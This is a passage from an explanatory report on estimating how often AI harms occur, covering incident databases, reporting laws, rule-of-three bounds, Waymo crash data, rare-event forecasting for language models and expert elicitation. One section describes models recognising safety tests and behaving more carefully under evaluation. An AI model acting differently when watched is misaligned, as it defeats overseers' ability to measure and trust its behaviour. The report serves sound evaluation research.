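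**Unclear attribution to AI.** Many titles in the AI Incident Database contain "purportedly" or "allegedly" because nobody has established that AI made the video or caused the crash. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record whether AI helped to find or exploit a flaw. They expect the problem to get worse, because attacks without AI will become hard to find, leaving no baseline for comparison. Similarly, if two of the hospital group's six patients received wrong doses that a doctor had typed in by hand, the AI system accounts for only four of the reports.

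Developers rarely publish how often people use a system for a given purpose, so analysts usually have to estimate this exposure by combining sources such as surveys and web traffic.

### A rising count with a falling rate

The AI Incident Database recorded 55% more incidents in 2025 than in 2024, but this increase alone doesn't show whether harms per use rose or fell. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and the share of harms reported stayed the same, harms per use fell by about 22%. If the share reported also rose, harms per use fell further. If use grew by only 20% and the share reported stayed the same, harms per use rose by about 30%.

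Mengesha and colleagues estimate exposure and harm separately in the case of chatbots and self-harm. They begin with a precisely worded question. Among conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many does the chatbot encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it? OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often its models responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers extended both figures to all chatbots:

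| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The number of harmful responses rose by two thirds, but the number per conversation fell by almost half. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12. Someone who looked only at those entries would have concluded that chatbots had become far more dangerous.

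The falling rate is less of a finding than it appears in the table, because it comes straight from OpenAI's assessment of its own models. The researchers assumed that 60% of responses were harmful until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that, then multiplied these shares by the number of conversations. The improvement may not hold for companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that exposure grew while the rate fell at only 59%, and the probability that both grew at 10%. In the remaining 32% of their simulations, at least one of the changes was too small to classify.

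Comparing two periods can show how harms have changed even when the share that gets reported is unknown. If the press covers 1% of harms in both years, a doubling of reports means a doubling of harms. This works only if coverage stays steady, which is unlikely for a subject as fashionable as AI. Mengesha and colleagues also decline to give an answer when the plausible values span more than a factor of 100. They left two other cases, cyberattacks and deepfake scams, unclassified, partly because attackers don't announce their failed attempts, so the exposure is unknown.

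### Where reporting is compulsory

Aviation has good data on both accidents and flights, because the law requires airlines to report accidents and they log every flight. A regulator can therefore calculate the number of accidents per flight. Investigators also classify causes consistently. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a classification system for aviation that sorts causes into four levels, including unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Among uses of AI, automated driving has the closest to this kind of data, because US regulators require companies to report crashes and some companies publish the miles they drive.

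The AI Incident Database added 18 entries on robotaxis, delivery robots and other physical systems between May and July 2026. They include a robotaxi that entered a flooded road and a delivery robot that crashed into a glass bus shelter. An engineer could learn a lot from each case, but the 18 entries can't be used to calculate an incident rate, because they cover different machines and the distances travelled are unknown.

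The hospital group is in a better position than most to estimate frequency because it knows its exposure and could require staff to report every serious harm. It would then have to check how many serious harms they missed.

### What the law requires

New laws require some companies to report AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the rules as they stood in May 2026:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Recipient |
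|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | State authorities |

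In 2027, New York's RAISE Act will add duties similar to California's. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged reports specifically about AI.

Incident reports filed under EU and California law probably won't support public estimates of how often incidents happen. The EU's reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and the California law doesn't require companies to publish theirs. The EU's definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Separate EU rules require providers to monitor their systems after release but don't specify how to analyse the data.

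If the hospital group's drafting system counts as high-risk, its six cases could reach a national authority. The authority could investigate each one and might well discover the outdated dosing table. But it would need the number of instructions to calculate a rate, and it could compare hospitals only if they all reported a similar share of their harms.

Incident reports are poorly suited to estimating the frequency of private or widespread harms, even when the law requires them. Few people will report a troubling conversation with a chatbot, so Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. California's law has a different limitation because its definition of catastrophic risk, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, requires more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Even if developers reported every such case, the first might not occur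 for many years.

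## Estimating the frequency of events seldom or never seen

Even perfect reporting yields no data on a harm that has not happened yet. But a record without failures is still some evidence of how often a system fails, because a system that fails often would probably fail at least once in a long test.

### The rule of three

Suppose the hospital group tests its drafting system on *n* orders and finds no wrong drafts. If every draft has the same probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of a faultless test is:

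P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

By the usual convention, an analyst rejects any value of *p* that would give a faultless test less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. After 10,000 faultless drafts, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000, or 300 wrong drafts a year at a million instructions a year. The hospital group's original risk table has the same error rate, so a system with all the faults in that table would have a 1 in 20 chance of passing the test without an error. To lower the bound to one wrong draft a year, the group would need about 3 million faultless drafts, representative of real orders, or three years of normal use. A single wrong draft would raise the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, and the test would then need 4.7 million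 drafts.

The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. Jackson and colleagues point out that language models can fail in ways that hide the error. If the people marking the test drafts used the outdated dosing table and noticed only half the wrong doses, the bound after 10,000 apparently faultless drafts would be 600 a year.

### How far a driverless car has to drive

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, used the same reasoning to ask how many test miles would show that driverless cars are safe. Their benchmarks were the rates for American drivers in 2013:

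| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| that the rate is no higher than this, if the cars have no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| what the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that the rate is lower, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

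The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The second row is much higher because estimating a rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. The third row includes enough miles to give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

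A message to an engineering mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that this calculation considers only a car's mileage. Nobody would put a car on the road without other reasons to think it safe, so the message favors estimating how much the driving adds to people's existing confidence.

Confidence before the test can matter as much as the test itself. Suppose a hospital manager is 90% sure that the drafting system makes one error per million drafts, and gives the other 10% to a rate of 300 per million. After 10,000 drafts without an error, the manager's probability for the worse rate falls from 10% to about 0.6%. For a colleague who started at 50%, it falls to about 5%. According to the message, strong claims are still hard to prove, because confidence after the test depends heavily on confidence before it.

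### What Waymo's record can settle

By June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It publishes comparisons with human drivers in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published differences and percentages:

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
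| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

These reductions are far larger than chance could explain. Even for serious injuries, a 95% Poisson interval around the three crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8, a reduction of between 85% and 99% if the human benchmark is right. The benchmark is uncertain because people don't report every crash, and Waymo corrects for this in the row for any injury but not in the other two. Waymo also leaves a crash out of the last row until it has obtained the police report. With only three crashes in that row, one late report would raise the count by a third.

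The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The analysis was independent, though the mileage still came from Waymo. The institute could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because none of them disclose their mileage.

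Waymo's data can't settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's table, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only come close to the usual standard of evidence. The national rate also includes driving on freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has too few miles for a significant result and does not report deaths separately. It has also simulated how its software would have driven in past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations cannot reveal crashes that only a driverless car would have, because they replay crashes that humans had.

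A single city may have too few miles to show a reduction in crashes, even if none have occurred. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it has driven only 8.6 million miles. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 such crashes per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22. In Los Angeles, Waymo has driven 67 million miles with no such crashes. The upper bound there is 0.045, below the benchmark of 0.15, so the data there support a reduction.

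The comparison also covers only surface streets in cities with little snow. It says nothing about freeways, where Waymo has run into trouble.

### Near misses and precursors

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports no injuries or collisions, but on November 11 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective actions. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department cited the fact that incursions kept happening despite those actions.

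The department was acting on precursors, which are events that complete part of a risk pathway. A near miss is a precursor that stopped just short of harm. Precursors are useful because they are much more common than the harm. An analyst can estimate how often the harm occurs by multiplying the frequency of a precursor by the chance that harm follows, as in the hospital group's risk table.

In its first month, the hospital group would expect about 25 wrong drafts and, most likely, no serious harm. The rule of three, applied to the absence of harm alone, gives an upper bound of 3 serious harms a month, or 36 a year. The 25 wrong drafts are much more informative. If pharmacists miss 5% of wrong drafts and 10% of the missed drafts cause serious harm, the estimate is 1.5 serious harms a year, with a range of about 1.0 to 2.2 from chance variation in the number of wrong drafts.

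This narrow range assumes that the 5% and the 10% are known. If the pharmacists use the same outdated dosing table as the AI system, the answer is 10.5 a year, and counting wrong drafts, however many, would not reveal this unless someone also checked what the pharmacists miss. To estimate injuries from the construction-zone incidents in the same way, an analyst would need to know how many closures the cars encountered and how often driving into one ends in a collision.

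Precursors must also be events that can lead to the harm in question. In 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reports, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour. A fall in the number of these minor collisions would be weak evidence about deaths, which usually have other causes.

### Extrapolating from the worst test results

A safety test may contain a thousand prompts, while people send the most popular language models billions of prompts a day. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) expect that events nobody saw during development will become prominent in use.

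*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts rare or unseen behaviours from something like near misses. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt might produce 999 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions. The paper defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Even when the model refuses every prompt in a test, some of those prompts may have had a relatively high elicitation probability.

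The method has four steps:

1. Draw a set of test prompts from the same distribution as the prompts expected in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each prompt, either from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words or by sampling many answers.
3. Take the ten highest values, convert each to the score −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
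4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is 0.75:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability that one prompt in this many exceeds | −ln p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.2 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.9 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | 5.2 | Forecast |
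| 100,000 | 2.1% | 3.9 | Forecast |

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, is the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes approach one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is straight. If the real tail has another shape, the forecast will be wrong, and a small test may not reach far enough into the tail to reveal the difference.

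For their main experiment, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results for up to 90,000 others, or for simulated deployments of up to 500,000 prompts. The baseline was a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. These are average errors, converted from the logarithms in the paper:

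| What they forecast | Error of the tail method | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a given elicitation probability | Factor of 6–7 | Factor of 2,000–11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 prompts) | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

An error by a factor of 50 is large, but most of these probabilities were tiny. For the worst prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have missed by much more than 50. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Overestimates are safer, but a developer relying on the method would still be falsely reassured in about a third of cases.

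The method did less well when used to choose between two models by predicting which would find the more dangerous prompt for the same computing budget. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. It tended to overestimate, and more so the further ahead it forecast.

In some ways, forecasting was also easier in the experiments than it would be in real use. Most of them measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, although a model can give the same instructions in many wordings. In a smaller test with freely sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time. The longest extrapolation covered a factor of about a thousand, but going from a thousand test prompts to a billion requires a factor of a million. The researchers expect the line to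 continue that far, but nobody can check this directly before release.

#### Newer methods

Several methods from 2026 measure rare failures more directly by making them happen more often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers build an unsafe version of the model, sample from it, and reduce the weight of each harmful output according to how much more likely the unsafe version was to produce it than the original. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, while 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures.

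Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, need no second model. They pause the model partway through its answers, use its internal activity to judge which unfinished answers seem to be heading towards the failure, and give those more of the sampling budget. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of less rare stages and multiplies their conditional probabilities, much as an event tree does. Three stages with a 1% chance each give a probability of one in a million. The paper targets probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

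The first two of these methods need access to the model's internals. Making failures more common also doesn't correct an unrepresentative set of prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead applies Jones and colleagues' forecast to AI agents and fine-tunes them so that their worst risk scores follow the forecast line more closely. This could make a forecast more trustworthy, but the agents may still fail too often.

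All these estimates depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) therefore reports its results under three definitions. The narrowest includes only harmful answers, the next adds answers to prompts the model should have refused, and the broadest adds gibberish. An analyst who wants the frequency of harm should start from the narrowest.

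### From test results to frequency in use

Both the rule of three and the tail forecasts rely on the same argument:

1. The system failed rarely or never in *n* tests.
2. The tests resemble real use.
3. The tests are independent of each other.
4. The system in use is the same as the system in the tests.
5. The system behaves the same way when people are testing it.
6. Therefore, the system will fail about as rarely in use.

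The first premise is a matter of record, as long as the testers recognise failures. There is evidence against each of the next four.

#### Do the tests resemble real use?

Suppose the hospital group's 10,000 test drafts include none for children. If 2% of real orders are for children and the system gets 1 in 100 of those wrong, it will make 200 wrong drafts a year that the group could not find by testing more adult orders. Waymo's surface-street record has a similar gap, since it covers none of the freeway closures that led to the California ban. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the prompts people use differ from those in the test, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model.

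The best remedy is to draw the tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take past conversations, strip out identifying details, replace the old model's reply with one from the new model, and count how often the new model misbehaves. The tests used about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

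OpenAI recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking before seeing real data for the model. For behaviours whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts from replayed conversations had the right direction in 92% of cases. Forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts were right in only 54%. This is good evidence that realistic prompts matter, although predicting the direction of change is easier than predicting the frequency.

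The hospital group could replay a year of old orders in the same way. A million drafts without a fault would lower the upper bound to 3 a year, though somebody would have to check at least every draft that differed from the one the pharmacists had approved.

Replaying old conversations can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur almost 5,000 times a day. Old conversations also can't include uses that people won't try until the new model exists. Researchers outside the companies can't see private conversations, and *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines public chat data as a substitute.

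Agents are the hardest case, because their behaviour depends on files, networks and other programs that a test has to recreate. OpenAI paused internal use of a model that worked on long tasks after incidents with it, and built new tests from the failures it had seen. OpenAI recommends that tests match the length and variety of real tasks. Tests built from known failures are useful for checking a fix, but they are harder than ordinary use, so the failure rate in them does not measure how often the model fails in practice.

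#### Are the tests independent?

If the 10,000 test drafts came from 500 different orders, each run 20 times, they would provide much more information about random variation in the system's answers than about variation between orders. In the extreme case, where the system always gets a given order right or always gets it wrong, the drafts amount to only 500 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 300 wrong drafts a year to 6,000.

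Failures in use can also share a cause, as they probably did when the three Waymos entered the same closure. A shared cause makes several failures at once more likely, which matters if one emergency crew or one pharmacist has to deal with them all.

An analyst can make this premise largely true by counting situations instead of runs. The closure then counts as one event, and the hospital group's *n* is 500. But a convincing test needs many more different situations, which are harder to obtain than repeat runs.

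#### Does the system stay the same?

If the hospital's supplier replaces the model every three months, each version produces about 250,000 drafts. Even if a version made no mistakes, its upper bound would still be 12 wrong drafts a year when it was replaced. No version could reach a bound of one wrong draft a year if each were assessed only on its own drafts.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in Sataua's report that Waymo's cars and their software have changed since they drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety technology, that recent miles make up most of its total, and that it assesses every new release separately before deploying it. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether Waymo's cars have so far crashed less than human drivers. The pooled record is weaker evidence about the next release,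 because a single update could introduce a new fault into every car.

If the changes are small, an analyst can treat the record of older versions as a reason for confidence in the new version before its own tests begin, as the mailing-list message suggests for cars. The analyst must judge how much has changed to decide how much weight to give that record. With software, the analyst can also often rerun all the old tests on each new version, which no one can do with 271 million miles of real traffic.

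#### Does the system behave the same way when tested?

Unlike a pump, a language model can sometimes tell a test from normal operation. Williams and colleagues say that most safety evaluations are generally recognisable as tests. If the drafting system recognised 90% of its test orders and handled them more carefully, only 1,000 of the 10,000 faultless drafts would show how it normally behaves, and the bound would rise to 3,000 wrong drafts a year. If it recognised all of them, the test would provide no bound.

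Replayed conversations help here too, because they began as real requests. The OpenAI researchers measured whether models recognise a test, and replayed conversations looked much closer to real traffic than traditional evaluations did. Developers can also repeat the frequency measurement on real traffic after release and compare the result with the earlier estimate. That comparison comes too late for a harm that must not happen even once. An agent may also still recognise a test from its simulated tools.

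## Estimating frequency from expert judgement

Some harms have never happened, have no common precursors and are too dangerous to reproduce in a test. To estimate how often one of them will occur, an analyst has to ask people who know the subject. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates from specialists, including how uncertain the specialists are about them. Analysts also use it to estimate single missing values in a model, such as the pharmacists' miss rate in a hospital that has never audited it.

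An expert's probability estimate is a degree of belief, but it can be used like a frequency if the expert has a good record. If someone gave a 10% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and about ten of them happened, that person is well calibrated, and their next 10% estimate deserves some trust. Without such a record, nobody knows whether the events an expert calls 10% likely happen 1% of the time or 40%.

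The meaning of an estimate also depends on the exact question. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys specialists about AI. In 2025 it asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as "rapid". The average answer was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected. A predicted share differs from a probability because someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" thinks it almost impossible that most of the panel will.

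### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

Suppose the hospital group worries that one faulty software update could corrupt doses on every ward at once, which has never happened. It asks three experts how many of 1,000 similar hospital groups would suffer this in a year. It can organise the questioning in three well-known ways.

The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, works in rounds:

1. Each expert answers the same questions alone and gives reasons.
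2. The analyst sends everyone the answers and reasons, without names.
3. The experts revise their answers or keep them.
4. After two or three rounds, the analyst pools the final answers.

Anonymity keeps a famous expert from swaying the others. But experts may also move towards the group's middle estimate without any new evidence, and the narrower spread then looks as if they had learned something.

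The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between experts. Each expert first privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. Starting with the extremes discourages people from choosing one number and adding a small margin around it. The experts then see each other's anonymous answers and discuss them to clear up misreadings and share evidence, without having to agree. Afterwards they answer again in private. The analyst converts the ranges to a common confidence level by scaling the distance from the best estimate to each end. For example, if an expert's best estimate is 10 and they are 60% confident in a range of 4 to 25, multiplying both distances by 80/60 gives an 80% range of 2 to 30. The analyst then usually takes a plain average across the experts.

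Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Besides the real question, the experts answer perhaps ten seed questions, to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each one, they give a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value it has a 5% chance of exceeding. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth should land in the four resulting intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst measures the departure from these shares:

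D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ the observed share of true answers in each interval and pᵢ the expected share. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large, calculated from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, an expert with 1, 4, 4 and 1 true answers in the four intervals scores 0.83. An overconfident expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores 0.002.

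The analyst multiplies the expert's calibration score by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, to get the expert's weight. Experts below a cutoff get no weight. The information score varies much less than the calibration score, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

The pooling rule can matter more than the questioning. Say the hospital group's experts answer 1, 10 and 200 in 1,000:

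| Pooling rule | Pooled answer per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 70 |
| Median | 10 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 13 |
| Performance weights of 70%, 30% and 0% | 4 |
| Performance weights of 10%, 10% and 80% | 161 |

If each expert is equally likely to be right, the plain average is the correct expected frequency, but it depends almost entirely on the most worried expert's answer. The median would stay at 10 even if that expert answered 900 instead of 200. Performance weights justify favouring one expert over another only if skill at the seed questions carries over to the real question. An analyst should publish the individual answers, because readers can't tell from a single pooled figure how widely the experts disagree.

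### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, applied the Delphi method to the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. The team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers, other experts' comments, and a language model's summary of those comments.

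Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The team recruited them through its own database, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. It invited 826 people through its database and referrals, and 163 of them (20%) took part. Participants rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

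MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, says it asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur from" a named risk in 2025–2030. They divided 100 points among five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The experts did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for a world with "pragmatic", cost-effective measures.

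Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, or a loss of at least $100 billion, or one of several harms without a price, such as the global collapse of democracy. Experts were to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic measures |
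|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average of at least 10%. With pragmatic measures, five still exceeded 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

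The intervals show how precisely the study measured the average, not how far the experts agreed. About 120 people rated dangerous capabilities, so the standard deviation of their answers must have been about 27 percentage points to produce an interval this wide. Since nobody can answer below zero, many experts must have answered well below 21.5% and a minority far above it, and the median would probably have been lower than the average. Saeri and colleagues confirm that disagreement was greatest about the catastrophic end of the scale. On AI that pursues its own goals, some experts expected severe harm within five years, while others thought current systems could not have goals of their own.

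The percentages for the 18 risks can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe either. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But several of the percentages may describe the same event. For example, an AI-designed bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The study didn't include a question about the overall chance.

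MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, presents the results as chances of catastrophe. The paper describes them more carefully, as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. It also acknowledges that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts and may worry most about their own specialities.

The money threshold makes the figures hard to interpret, because losses can add up to a "catastrophe" without any single disaster. One expert on discrimination reasoned in yearly totals and doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost much below $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over five years.

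A later survey with a different question produced a lower estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance of any AI-driven event of that size by 2031. The Delphi average for dangerous capabilities alone is higher, even though its threshold is 1 million deaths instead of 50. Intangible harms, accumulated losses, the use of averages instead of medians, and the choice of experts could each explain part of the gap. Using either number in a risk model without the question behind it would misrepresent what the experts estimated.

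### How experts' forecasts have turned out

The Delphi forecasts run until 2030, but other forecasts about AI have already met their test. Several of these studies also asked superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions:

| Event | Experts' forecast | Superforecasters' forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (asked in 2022) | 8.6% | 2.3% | Reached in July 2025 |
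| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 (asked in 2025) | 10% | Similar | Two solved by November 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 (asked in April–May 2026) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| Share of novices who complete three virus-related lab tasks with AI (mid-2025) | 40% (virologists) | 16% | 5.2% |

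The first row comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, which the institute reviews in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Across the Olympiad and three AI benchmarks, experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7%. These four results probably share a cause, faster general progress in AI, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

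LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The median expert gave AI a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A week before that proof, forecasters expected it in 2035, according to a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which explains some of the low forecasts but doesn't excuse forecasters who thought the mathematics was out of reach.

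The software forecast stands out most for how quickly AI progress approached it. When the survey opened on April 20, AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks. Within three weeks, a new model had achieved more than four fifths of the increase in task length that experts expected by the end of the year, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

#### Forecasts of biological risk

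Forecasts about biology have missed in both directions. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting lab experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but when researchers ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

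By the experts' own reasoning, the risk had already risen fivefold without their knowing it. They also expected safeguards to lower the risk. The median expert put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if, in that same scenario, AI companies hardened their models against misuse and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers.

A later laboratory trial, by contrast, suggested that forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help novices. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use AI. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compared the results with the forecasts of 77 people. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed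 with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The actual figures were 6.6% (about five people) with the internet alone and 5.2% (about four) with AI. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, but a rise from 12% to 27% looks unlikely.

Experts therefore underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners at a lab bench. An analyst can't correct both errors by scaling every forecast in the same direction. The trial covered only models from mid-2025, and forecasters expected the success rate with AI to rise to 11% by 2030.

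The forecasters' estimates of the final harm changed little after they saw the trial's results. Their median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of their first forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, so the estimate depended far more on which forecaster one believed than on the trial. That range was much narrower in the second survey. By then the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the results, and both may have contributed to the agreement.

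#### Whose forecasts to trust

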